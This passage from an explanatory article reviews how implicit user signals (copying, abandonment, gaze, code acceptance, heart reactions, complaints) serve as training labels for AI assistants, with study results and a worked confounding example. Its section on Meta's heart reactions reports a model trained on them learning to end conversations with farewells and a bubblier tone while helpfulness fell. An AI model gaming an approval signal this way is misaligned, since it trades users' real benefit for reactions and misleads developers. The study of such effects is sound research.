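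Collecting more of the same data does not help, because the log only shows the product $sc$. The same 24% would appear if 40% of users were satisfied and 60% of those copied. The propensity to copy also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues, in their work on clicks and copies, note that people who ask factual questions often copy good answers to keep a record of them. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel has little reason to copy anything, however good the advice. (The positive labels are not entirely safe either, since people sometimes copy an answer to show a friend how bad it is.)

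Potts and Sudhof tried to estimate how often AI assistants fail without users showing it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of trouble, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. Their counts imply that about 57% of the conversations without any sign of trouble contained a failure.

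However, an AI annotator, rather than the users, classified the failures, working from a list of features that several models had tagged in each conversation. GPT-5.4 agreed with Opus 4.6 in 94% of cases when both worked from such lists, but in only 86% when both worked from the conversations themselves. Two models can also agree because they share the same mistaken idea of what a user wanted.

A user's silence should be better evidence that a response worked when the assistant fails less often. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw these responses, so nobody could complain. Silence is probably also better evidence in some fields than in others. Visible failures were most strongly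 associated with software development, where users can often spot a mistake and tend to point it out.

Developers try to interpret leaving more often than any other form of silence. The most common invisible failure in the WildChat sample was what Potts and Sudhof call the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation. *TRACE* counts an abrupt exit as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction with a weight of 1.0, the same as a thumbs-down. That alone is enough to send the session for further diagnosis, so a user who closes the window after getting a perfect answer may trigger one. Less certain signals have a weight of 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7, and cannot trigger a diagnosis however many there are, because the system uses the strongest signal instead of adding them up.

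Whether people come back to an assistant is easier to record than why they left. Nam and colleagues compared the mood of programmers' messages over four weeks with whether they used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so programmers whose messages showed a worse mood were slightly less likely to return. Whether someone returns also reflects weeks of use, so when they don't, a developer can't tell which response was at fault.

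### Reading time, gaze and mouse movement

Even a user who types nothing may scroll, pause or reread. Search companies have long used such signals, and *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) applies them to AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. It records how long the summary and the ordinary results are on screen, which results the user opens, and what the user searches for next. Clicks are harder to interpret here than in ordinary search because a good summary may leave the user no reason to open a result.

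In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested how much gaze and mouse movements add to the text of a response when predicting which response a person prefers. They recruited paid participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them question language models about topics they had chosen. Software used a webcam to estimate where each person was looking, and recorded gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. In 695 comparisons, participants saw two responses side by side and said which they preferred. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the stated preference from features of the recordings, such as how far down each response a person had read and how long they had spent on it.

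Reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier with behavioural features reached 64%. It reached 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data, so mouse data, which any website can collect, was the more useful of the two. Response length, which ordinary reward models often rely on heavily, counted for much less in this classifier than reading time and mouse position. But length still affected the mouse data, because people have to move the mouse into a long response to scroll through it, so the mouse follows their eyes. In short responses, mouse position and gaze were only weakly related, and the classifier relied much more on gaze.

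The 64% accuracy is probably an overestimate. Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the examples they later used to test the classifier. With all the features included, accuracy was 61%. Some features also cover the time when participants were entering their preferences, so they may partly reflect the act of rating, which an ordinary user would not perform. The classifier predicted stated preferences, so even with perfect accuracy it would only reproduce explicit ratings, including the weaknesses described earlier.

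People pay attention to a response for many reasons besides approval. Participants read the left response faster than the right one. Some read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the response. A person may linger over a paragraph because it is interesting or because it makes no sense, and their familiarity with the topic also affects their reading speed.

### Edited drafts and accepted code

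A developer can get a label from editing by comparing the assistant's draft with the version the user keeps. What the user changed can be more useful than how much they changed. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues describe two earlier methods, PRELUDE and CIPHER, that infer a written description of the user's preferences from the edits and add it to later prompts. But people also edit to add facts the assistant couldn't have known, or because they changed their minds. The value of an unedited draft as evidence depends on who checked it. In a classroom trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, and approved the vast majority of its messages without edits. Their approval is better evidence than that of a student who submits an unedited essay while rushing to meet a deadline.

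Programming tools produce a similar label every time someone presses Tab to accept a suggestion. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether accepting more suggestions went with better work. They randomly assigned most of their 243 participants, mainly computer science students, to work without AI, with code suggestions, or with a chat assistant. Each person had 35 minutes to solve as many programming tasks as possible. The models are long out of date, but the comparison between labels is still useful.

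| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat responses with code copied | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Rated helpfulness, 1–10 | 4.19 | 3.3 | 5.09 |
| Seconds per task compared with no AI (average 400) | +10 | −64 | −78 |

Acceptance and copying rates ranked the models in the same order as the helpfulness ratings, but not in the order of time saved. Programmers accepted GPT-3.5's suggestions three times as often as CodeLlama-34b's, yet the two models saved nearly the same amount of time. CodeLlama-34b also had a lower acceptance rate than CodeLlama-7b, which saved no time. This reversal is uncertain because each condition had only about 25 to 35 people, and neither the acceptance gap between the two CodeLlama models nor the 64 seconds that CodeLlama-34b saved was statistically significant. The time figures also combine suggestions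 and chat. Participants complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat was slow, both of which could have discouraged people from using the model without slowing them down much.

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on the programmer and the moment. Participants were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past tended to be more likely to accept new ones. A difference in acceptance rate between two models could therefore reflect their users' habits.

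Programmers also sometimes press Tab to accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 persisted more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, consistent with the time each model saved. A minute is short, but persistence seems a better label than acceptance, and it takes almost no effort to collect.

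Rejection is harder to record than acceptance. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a suggestion as cancelled only if the programmer presses Escape, clicks, or moves the cursor. If the programmer keeps typing, the suggestion counts as neither accepted nor cancelled. These cancellations are better evidence of rejection than silence is, though people also move the cursor for unrelated reasons.

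Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested how accepting code suggestions relates to attention. Their tool offered 55 programming students one line of code at a time and occasionally planted a wrong one, such as code that counted down where the student needed to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the planted errors, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is built in, since anyone who accepts every suggestion will accept the errors too. The correlation between acceptance rate and the number of tests the finished program passed was −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero with 55 students.

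Hutchison and colleagues separated the suggestions that students kept after pressing Tab from those they changed immediately. On average, students kept 17.1 and changed 17.7. Both would look like approval in a log that recorded only the keypress.

### Success with help and success alone

Developers can see whether a task was finished without guessing the user's opinion, but completion doesn't show how much the assistant contributed. The user might have succeeded without it, or it might have done everything. Completion can also be too coarse to show a real benefit. Mozannar and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of tasks people completed with any of the models, although the better models seemed to help people work faster.

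Someone who wants a tax form filled in may not care about learning how, but a student benefits from finishing an exercise only if they can do the next one alone. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured both how students did in practice and how they did alone, in a school experiment with nearly a thousand students. According to KQED, teachers first reviewed a lesson, and classes then practised the same problems with a ChatGPT-style assistant, an AI tutor or no AI, assigned at random. Afterwards the students took a test on their own. They went through this cycle four times in the autumn of 2023.

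Access to the ChatGPT-style assistant raised practice grades by 48%, and access to the tutor, whose instructions were meant to protect learning, raised them by 127%. On the later exam, students who had used the ChatGPT-style assistant scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the tutor largely avoided this harm. A developer using practice grades as the outcome signal would have correctly chosen the tutor over the ChatGPT-style assistant, but would also have wrongly concluded that the ChatGPT-style assistant was much better than no AI.

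The chat logs suggest why. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most students with the ordinary assistant just asked for the answer, and the assistant's answer was right only 51% of the time. Models now make far fewer arithmetic mistakes, so copying should raise practice grades further, but students won't learn more from it. Asking the students would not have revealed the problem either, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

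AI help doesn't always have this effect. Deming (2026) reviewed 75 studies of AI in education, mostly randomised trials, in *The education of an AI skeptic*, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. He concludes that AI can be an excellent tutor for students who do their own thinking first. This makes assisted success harder to use as a label, because a student who scores well with AI may have learned a lot or nothing. Deming also describes a Brown University course that officially banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm and 49% on a supervised final. The exams may have differed in difficulty, and many students dropped the course before the final, but few teachers would use the 96% to judge what the class knew.

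Averages like these don't show whether an individual's success with AI help indicates how well that person would do alone. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, using Othello, a board game in which the player with more discs at the end wins. In their main comparison, 111 people played the end of a game with help from an assistant built on GPT-5.5, then played two similar endgames alone. The assistant had access to the best next move and would reveal it if asked. Another 100 people played all three endgames without AI.

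People with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. The two groups did about equally well in the games they played alone. Among the 97 people with the assistant who finished every game, those who scored higher with help tended to score lower without it (correlation −0.307).

After the unassisted games, participants rated how successful they had been, and these ratings correlated at 0.41 with how well they had played. Self-ratings were moderately useful for telling stronger players from weaker ones, but misleading for comparing the groups, because people who had used the assistant felt more successful than those who hadn't, without having played significantly better. Participants gave these ratings after playing alone, so the correlation is little evidence of how well they could have judged their own ability straight after being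 helped.

How people talked to the assistant partly explains the reversal. Those who more often asked outright for the next move did better in the assisted game (a correlation of 0.375) and worse alone (−0.222). Those who more often explained their own reasoning did no better in the assisted game (−0.052) but did better alone (0.358). These are only correlations, and weaker players may simply have asked for more moves. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out by measuring skill before the assistant became available, but those measures hardly predicted performance even among people who never had AI.

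Two participants in the study show that the usual labels can be badly misleading. One asked "where?!" and then "now?" four times in a 68-second conversation and narrowly won the assisted game, but averaged only 24 discs playing alone, well below the median of 28.5. The other asked about general principles, never requested a move, and lost the assisted game badly with 19 discs. This person called the assistant unhelpful but then averaged 36 discs alone, tying for the best result in the study.

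## Which kind of signal has produced better models?

A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model, one on users' ratings and one on their behaviour, with the same users, the same prompts and the same number of labels. It would also train a third copy on the same text with the labels shuffled or left out, because a model can improve just from training on more text of the right kind. No experiment with real users meets all these conditions. The closest is a 2018 experiment on translated product titles, not an assistant's answers.

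### Stars and searches at eBay

eBay translated Spanish-speaking shoppers' queries into English, searched for matching products, and translated the product titles into Spanish. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) trained a translation model on two signals that shoppers left on such titles.

One signal was a rating of one to five stars, which shoppers could give a translated title when they moved the mouse over it to see the English original. They rated 69,412 titles, and about half got five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the same translations, their averages had almost no correlation with the shoppers' averages (−0.05). This may be partly because the translations were hard to rate, since the annotators hardly agreed with each other either (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12). Most of these titles are strings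 of keywords, and it's hard to say what a three-star translation of one would look like. Shoppers may also have been rating the product, the photo or the sale.

The other signal came from clicks. When a shopper clicked a translated title in the search results, eBay stored the title with the query. Kreutzer and colleagues removed the records where the translation of the query or the search itself had probably gone wrong, which left 164,065. Because a click has no score, they scored each translation by the share of the query's words that appeared in it. Their most successful version rewarded each matching word separately. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked a title that called the lock a "cerradura". That title scored 0.5 because only "bicicleta" matched. Training on this reward pushes the model towards the shopper's word, "candado".

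The starting model had not been trained on product titles. The table gives results in BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Further training | Star-rated titles | Clicked titles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Stars as the reward | 28.19 | – |
| The same stars, shuffled among the titles | 28.19 | – |
| All logged translations, feedback ignored | 34.47 | 34.39 |
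| Only translations with five stars, or with every query word | 34.35 | 34.17 |
| A random subset of the same size | 34.16 | 34.13 |
| Matching query words as the reward | – | 34.52 |

Training on real and shuffled star ratings gave the same result, so the model learned nothing from the ratings. The same algorithm did learn from simulated rewards calculated from human translations, gaining 1.81 points, and shuffling those rewards removed the gain.

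The six-point gain came from imitating the logged translations, regardless of how shoppers had rated them. The translations came from eBay's production system, which could already translate titles. Training on only the five-star titles was not significantly better than training on a random subset.

Rewarding query words added 0.13 points to the result from clicked titles without any feedback, a statistically significant but tiny difference. The share of query words in the translations rose more, from 63.2% to 68.1%, though training rewarded the use of those words.

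The click itself seems to have contributed little or nothing. Clicked titles without the query words scored 34.39, and star-rated titles without the stars scored 34.47. Kreutzer and colleagues did not train on titles that shoppers saw and passed over, so the click's exact effect is unknown. The useful part was the query, a few Spanish words a shopper had written to describe the product they wanted, which is closer to a fragment of a human translation than to a reaction. The study supports the claim that training on shoppers' words improved the model slightly more than training on their star ratings. Later papers cite it for a broader claim. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), for example, mentions it as a case where implicit signals "proved more useful than explicit star ratings".

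In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues started from a recurrent network trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs. Current language models are trained on far more product listings, so most of the six-point gain would probably disappear if the experiment started from one of them. Developers have also become better at predicting ratings. The eBay team trained a small network on about 62,000 rated titles, and its predictions correlated with new ratings at only 0.12. Seven years later, Meta trained a much larger network on a million examples and could predict its users' reactions quite well.

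### Heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret, and related to long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down by checking whether people who gave them on their first day with Meta AI were still active in days 8 to 14. When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying active were 8% higher, after adjusting for first-day usage. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in the share of thumbs-up, and 7% lower for thumbs-down.

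They chose hearts, but these figures are only correlations. Someone who likes the chatbot will both press more hearts and come back more often, so a model that collects more hearts will not necessarily retain more users. The later live tests counted hearts and did not measure whether users came back.

About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. To train the reward model, Han and colleagues put together a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although people may not have disliked those messages. The same problem arises with the uncopied responses that Wang and colleagues discuss. The reward model therefore estimates how likely people are to press the heart rather than how likely they are to be satisfied.

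Given one new response with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the responses it scored highest were warm, emotional and often farewells.

Han and colleagues also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single labeled responses instead of pairs. From a public set of annotators' comparisons, they kept one response per pair, labeled good or bad, and trained on those. Accuracy at picking the better of two responses fell by only about 3%, and the gap shrank with more data. However, each label came from an annotator comparing two responses side by side, so the test leaves out the differences between users that affect real logs.

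The researchers next tested whether the reward model could predict how a new version of the chatbot would do with users. They used it to score answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions, none trained to earn hearts. Across the versions, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users tried them. Ten versions is a small sample, but a company could reasonably use such a score to spot a release that users will like less.

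Then they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards at once. The helpfulness and safety rewards, both based on paid annotators' judgements, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
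| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. Chance can't explain that gain, but the smaller one is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 19%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may have sent many.

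Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only differences between reward scores matter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the losses are noticeable but not severe. If the score fell by 0.25 on every prompt, annotators would be expected to prefer the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time. A fall of 0.07 corresponds to about 52%.

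The best-known side effect is that the model started ending conversations, with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". It learned this because users often press the heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. When a user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn. One reply to a greeting said it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

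Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change was a bubblier tone. So the users' ratings produced a model that users rated higher, but there is little sign that it helped them more. The experiment also did not test behaviour as a signal, since Meta only added users' ratings to annotators' ratings.

### Replies, length and mood

An earlier Meta project, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), used only users' behaviour. The researchers had 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot for casual conversation, and users' replies to them. They trained classifiers to predict from a message whether the user would reply at all, reply at length, or reply in a good mood. Without changing BlenderBot itself, they had it draft 20 candidate messages and sent the one with the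 highest predicted chance of getting the desired reply.

Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. Messages chosen as likely to get a reply of at least 20 words won 12 percentage points more often than they lost. The margin was 9.5 points for messages chosen as likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words, and −1 point for those chosen as likely to get any reply at all. As a control, the researchers also chose the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability, and the margin was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

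The side effects also depended on the signal. A language model, which the researchers had checked against their own judgement, rated about 17% of the ordinary messages as controversial. This share rose to 24.5% when the software chose messages to get any reply, perhaps because people respond to provocation, and fell to 8.5% when it chose them to elicit joy. Choosing messages to get long replies left the share of controversial messages unchanged but raised the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%.

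All these labels came from the same users and conversations, so behavioural signals can differ from each other as much as one might expect them to differ from ratings. Pang and colleagues did not train any models on ratings, and they measured success by crowdworkers' opinions.

### Complaints as training data

More recent projects use the content of the user's next message. This makes it harder to see where an improvement comes from, because another language model usually rewrites the answer the user complained about.

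In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini write new answers and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate them. Some answers were to random prompts and others to prompts that had led to complaints. For the prompts that had led to complaints, GPT-4o-mini wrote one version with the complaint in view and one without it. They also used KTO to train on the praise and complaints as plain labels. GPT-4 scored the resulting models on MTBench, a set of 80 fairly short two-turn questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

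| Training data from WildChat | Vicuna, MTBench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MTBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts with complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

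Using the complaints produced the best MTBench scores but lowered WildBench scores. LMSYS data showed the same pattern, except that the complaints did not improve Mistral's MTBench score either. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and that model's answers to random prompts were enough for this.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows them less closely. That seems plausible, since the training prompt leaves out the user's complaint. If the user complained that a good summary should have been in French, the model learns to answer an English request in French.

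The KTO row most directly tests behaviour as a label. The labels made almost no difference to Vicuna and helped Mistral less than imitation did. But the labels were poor, because the classifier missed most of the feedback that people could find.

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) report better results from the same kind of log. They had GPT-4 find complaints in WildChat, summarise what each user wanted, and write a new answer to match. Pairing each new answer with the original gave 20,281 preference pairs. In another version of the data, the model being trained wrote both answers. Three small models trained on these pairs mostly beat copies trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. On one benchmark that corrects for length, Llama 3 won 34.2% of comparisons, while its UltraFeedback copy won 32.2%. Qwen 2 did slightly worse with the pairs GPT-4 had written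 (39.4% against 40.6%) but better with pairs it had written itself (42.6% against 38.3%).

The preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, not from people, so this result doesn't show that behaviour is a better signal than human ratings. The comparison is between GPT-4 with users' complaints and GPT-4 without them, and the two datasets also contain different prompts. Shi and colleagues note that dissatisfied users are more likely to give feedback, so their dataset overrepresents this group.

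In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model revise its answers in light of users' follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the revisions. As a control, which this kind of work needs, they repeated the procedure but had the model rewrite its answers from scratch, without showing it the earlier answer or the follow-up.

OpenAI's o3 compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones on held-out WildChat conversations. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time. Training on answers rewritten from scratch raised this to 46.3%, and training on answers rewritten using the user's follow-up message raised it to 52.0%. The users' messages therefore accounted for under a third of the gain. They added 0.5 points on one standard benchmark (35.2 against 34.7) and 1.2 on another (51.2 against 50.0).

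Most of the gain from training on follow-up messages depended on filtering the data. Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard revisions that scored lower than the original, along with other poor examples. Training added 23.4 points in the WildChat evaluation with this filter, but only 2.5 without it. A developer who wants to learn from follow-up messages this way therefore already needs a good way to judge answers.

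The small effect of the messages may also understate their value. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its answers with new ones from Llama, so some of the users' complaints would not have fitted the answers being revised. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, simulated users pointed to the step where a solution had gone wrong, using error labels from human annotators. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Feedback seems to be more useful when it is reliably about the response, though this test had no control with rewrites from scratch.

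Two papers from 2026 are more favourable to behavioural signals. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports that its word-by-word training on WildChat follow-ups improved models on standard tests of alignment and instruction following, without making them worse at other tasks. The method doesn't use a stronger model to write answers, so that can't explain the improvement. *WildReward* trained reward models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on users' reactions in real conversations. They matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters, and did especially well on tests of correctness. The paper attributes this to users' tendency to object to long, wrong answers. These results are the best evidence that reactions can replace annotated pairs for training reward models, although the models compared differ in more than their labels.

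### When a model keeps learning from reactions

Most of these projects trained once on a fixed log. A deployed model might learn from its users repeatedly, in which case mistakes in the labels affect the behaviour that produces the next labels. Kongsilp simulated this in an artificial online shop with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. Each day the model tried to buy 30 things for a simulated user, who then reacted, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp varied the judge and regularly tested the model on 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

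After two weeks, the model averaged 63 when the judge had access to the true outcome, compared with 14 without training. When the model judged its own work, its score rose to 55 in the first week, then fell to 27 by the end of the second. The judge most like an explicit rating accepted an attempt if the user had clearly praised it, and made no errors in interpreting the user's response. Training with this judge produced an average of 42, with individual runs ranging from 14 to 61.

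Training on these ideal ratings produced worse models than training on outcomes, even though none of the ratings was wrong. The user praised only perfect purchases and sometimes said nothing, so the judge accepted at most seven attempts in a run. In a later experiment with the same kind of user, the outcome judge accepted about 250 per run, partly because it also accepted purchases that were only half right. That experiment also tested a separate small model that chose which attempts to accept based on the user's words. Training on its choices gave an average score of 40, about the same as training on the ideal ratings.

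Users' reactions became much harder to read when the users were polite. Kongsilp gave them more realistic habits, such as thanking the assistant warmly for a failed attempt and leaving. An improved reader mistook some of these thanks for approval. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three of these failed attempts on the first night, scored between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered.

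The next reader first checked whether the message was a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs were at 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the outcome judge. But they fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of the accepted attempts were failures. The reader accepted about two attempts a day, compared with twenty for the outcome judge, and the small number of accepted attempts may have caused the decline. Kongsilp proposes testing this by limiting the outcome judge to two attempts a day, but nobody has yet run the test.

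Even a perfect reader fails if the user can't see what happened. In a second simulation, a larger model worked in customer service, changing bookings and orders in a database that customers never saw. They often thanked it sincerely after it had made the wrong change. As a result, 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures, and the model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. When the model was trained on true outcomes instead, its success rate still fell to 13%. With three runs each, the gap between the two versions could be chance. About three quarters of the successful conversations were about airline bookings, and the model improved at those while its other skills declined.

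The sizes of these effects won't carry over to a large assistant, because nearly all that the small model learned in the shop was to complete a purchase, which large models can already do. With the outcome judge, the small model went from buying something on 19% of the exam tasks to 99%, while the average quality of its purchases fell from 67 to 63. But large models' users are polite too, and often can't check the result, so the same wrong labels would appear in their logs.

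### Who compared what

Only Kreutzer and colleagues and Kongsilp trained on both kinds of signal, and neither gave them the same number of labels.

| Study | Signal | Data | Compared with | Result | Ratings and behaviour on equal terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Stars; words from search queries | 69,412 rated titles; 164,065 clicked titles | Shuffled stars; the same titles without feedback | No gain from stars, 0.13 BLEU from query words | Partly: same starting model, but different titles and training methods |
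| Han and colleagues | Heart reactions | 1 million examples, a tenth with hearts | Training on annotators' judgements only | Up to 28% more hearts, lower helpfulness score | No: ratings only |
| Pang and colleagues | Whether, how long and how happily users replied | 3.1 million chatbot messages | Ordinary messages | From −1 to +12 points, depending on the signal | No: behaviour only |
| *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* | Complaints and praise in messages | 20,000 conversations per training set | New answers to random prompts | Complaints helped in three of four MTBench tests, hurt in all four on WildBench | No: behaviour only |
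| Shi and colleagues | Complaints, rewritten into pairs | 20,281 pairs | GPT-4's own preferences | Better on most measures | No: no human ratings |
| Jin and colleagues | Follow-up messages | WildChat conversations from 1,268 users | Rewrites without the messages | 52.0% against 46.3% on WildChat, about equal on standard tests | No: behaviour only |
| *WildReward* | Reactions in conversations | Real chats | Conventional reward models | As good or better | No: the models differ in size as well |
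| Kongsilp | True outcomes; clear praise; reactions read by a model | 30 simulated purchases a day | Each other, in the same training loop | About 63, 42 and 40 after two weeks | Nearly, but with simulated users and far more outcome labels |

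## Why do differences in users' prior knowledge distort outcome labels?

Two students ask an assistant how compound interest works, and both solve a problem about it the next day. One had never heard of compound interest. The other had used the formula for years, only wanted to check an exponent, and would have solved the problem after reading almost anything. A usage log records both responses as successes, with no information that distinguishes them.

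If some responses go mostly to experts, those responses' success rates partly reflect what the experts already knew. Prior knowledge is then a *confounder*, something that affects both which response a user gets and how well the user does. If knowledgeable users were spread evenly over the responses, their prior knowledge would matter little, because it would raise every response's success rate together.

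### How the better response gets the lower score

Let $u$ stand for what a user knew before seeing the response. The success rate that a developer observes for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is an average over users with different levels of knowledge:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{success}\mid x,y] = \sum_u P(u\mid x,y)\;\mathbb{E}[\text{success}\mid x,y,u].$$

Here $P(u\mid x,y)$ is the share of users with knowledge $u$ among those who got this response. The developer would rather know how the response would do if everyone who sends the prompt received it, and for that the weights should be $P(u\mid x)$, the shares among everyone who sends it. The error is the difference between the two averages:

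$$\text{bias}(x,y) = \sum_u \big[P(u\mid x,y) - P(u\mid x)\big]\;\mathbb{E}[\text{success}\mid x,y,u].$$

(This assumes that among users with the same knowledge, nothing else that affects success, such as motivation, also affects which response they get.)

Suppose an assistant answers 2,000 people who ask about compound interest. It gives terse answers to 800 experts and 200 novices, and step-by-step answers to 200 experts and 800 novices.

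| | Terse answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who succeed | 90% of 800 | 92% of 200 |
| Novices who succeed | 30% of 200 | 50% of 800 |
| Success rate in the log | 78% | 58.4% |
| Success rate if all 2,000 got this answer | 60% | 71% |

The step-by-step answer is better for experts and much better for novices, yet its success rate in the log is almost 20 points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

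With only two groups of users, experts and novices, the bias in a response's success rate is the product of two differences. The first is the share of experts among the people who got the response minus their share among everyone who sent the prompt. The second is the experts' success rate with that response minus the novices'. For the terse answer, the bias is 0.3 × 0.6, so its success rate is 18 percentage points too high. For the step-by-step answer, it is −0.3 × 0.42, so its success rate is 12.6 points too low. There is no bias if experts and novices do equally well, or if both responses get the same mix of users.

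A developer who trained on this log would make the assistant worse. Suppose the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, the success rate is the reward, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimum from the first section would then be 88% terse answers, but it would be 25% if the success rates were correct. Preference pairs would also be distorted. If the developer pairs a success with a failure whenever a terse and a step-by-step answer had different outcomes, the terse answer wins 72% of the pairs, when it should win 38%. Most of the harm would fall on novices, whose success rate drops from 50% to 30% as the assistant switches to terse answers.

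### How much prior knowledge matters

The numbers above are invented, but search engine researchers have measured how much success depends on what people already know. In *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome*, Kiseleva, Montes García and colleagues (2015) tested 29 people on the programming languages Java and JavaScript, then had them search for answers to questions about each language. For each question, everyone got the same page of ten results in the same shuffled order, so the results shown could not explain why some people succeeded more than others.

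On average, five of the ten results supported a correct answer. People with higher test scores chose a correct answer more often, partly because they looked further down the page. A few people scored very low on the Java test but still found many correct answers. Kiseleva and colleagues think these people could recognise a correct answer without being able to produce it. A developer who used such a test to measure prior knowledge would misclassify them as novices.

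In *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, White, Dumais and Teevan (2009) used search logs to study the same question on a much larger scale, comparing experts and non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science. According to the summary in *Lessons from the Journey*, by Eickhoff, Teevan and colleagues, the experts had significantly more success in their own field and generally spent less time on each page. But the experts chose their own queries and visited different sites from the non-experts, so we can't use these logs to separate what they knew from what they read. The controlled experiment is small but doesn't have this problem.

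According to *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features, Topic Knowledge, and Task Products*, Kelly and Cool reported in 2002 that as people become more familiar with a topic, they read for less time and save a larger share of the documents they open. Yet search engines often treat a long visit as a sign of satisfaction, so an expert who finds the right line in ten seconds counts as less satisfied than a novice who struggles through the whole page. Using reading time as the label will therefore make a response that goes mainly to experts look worse than it is, whereas using success will make it look better than it is.

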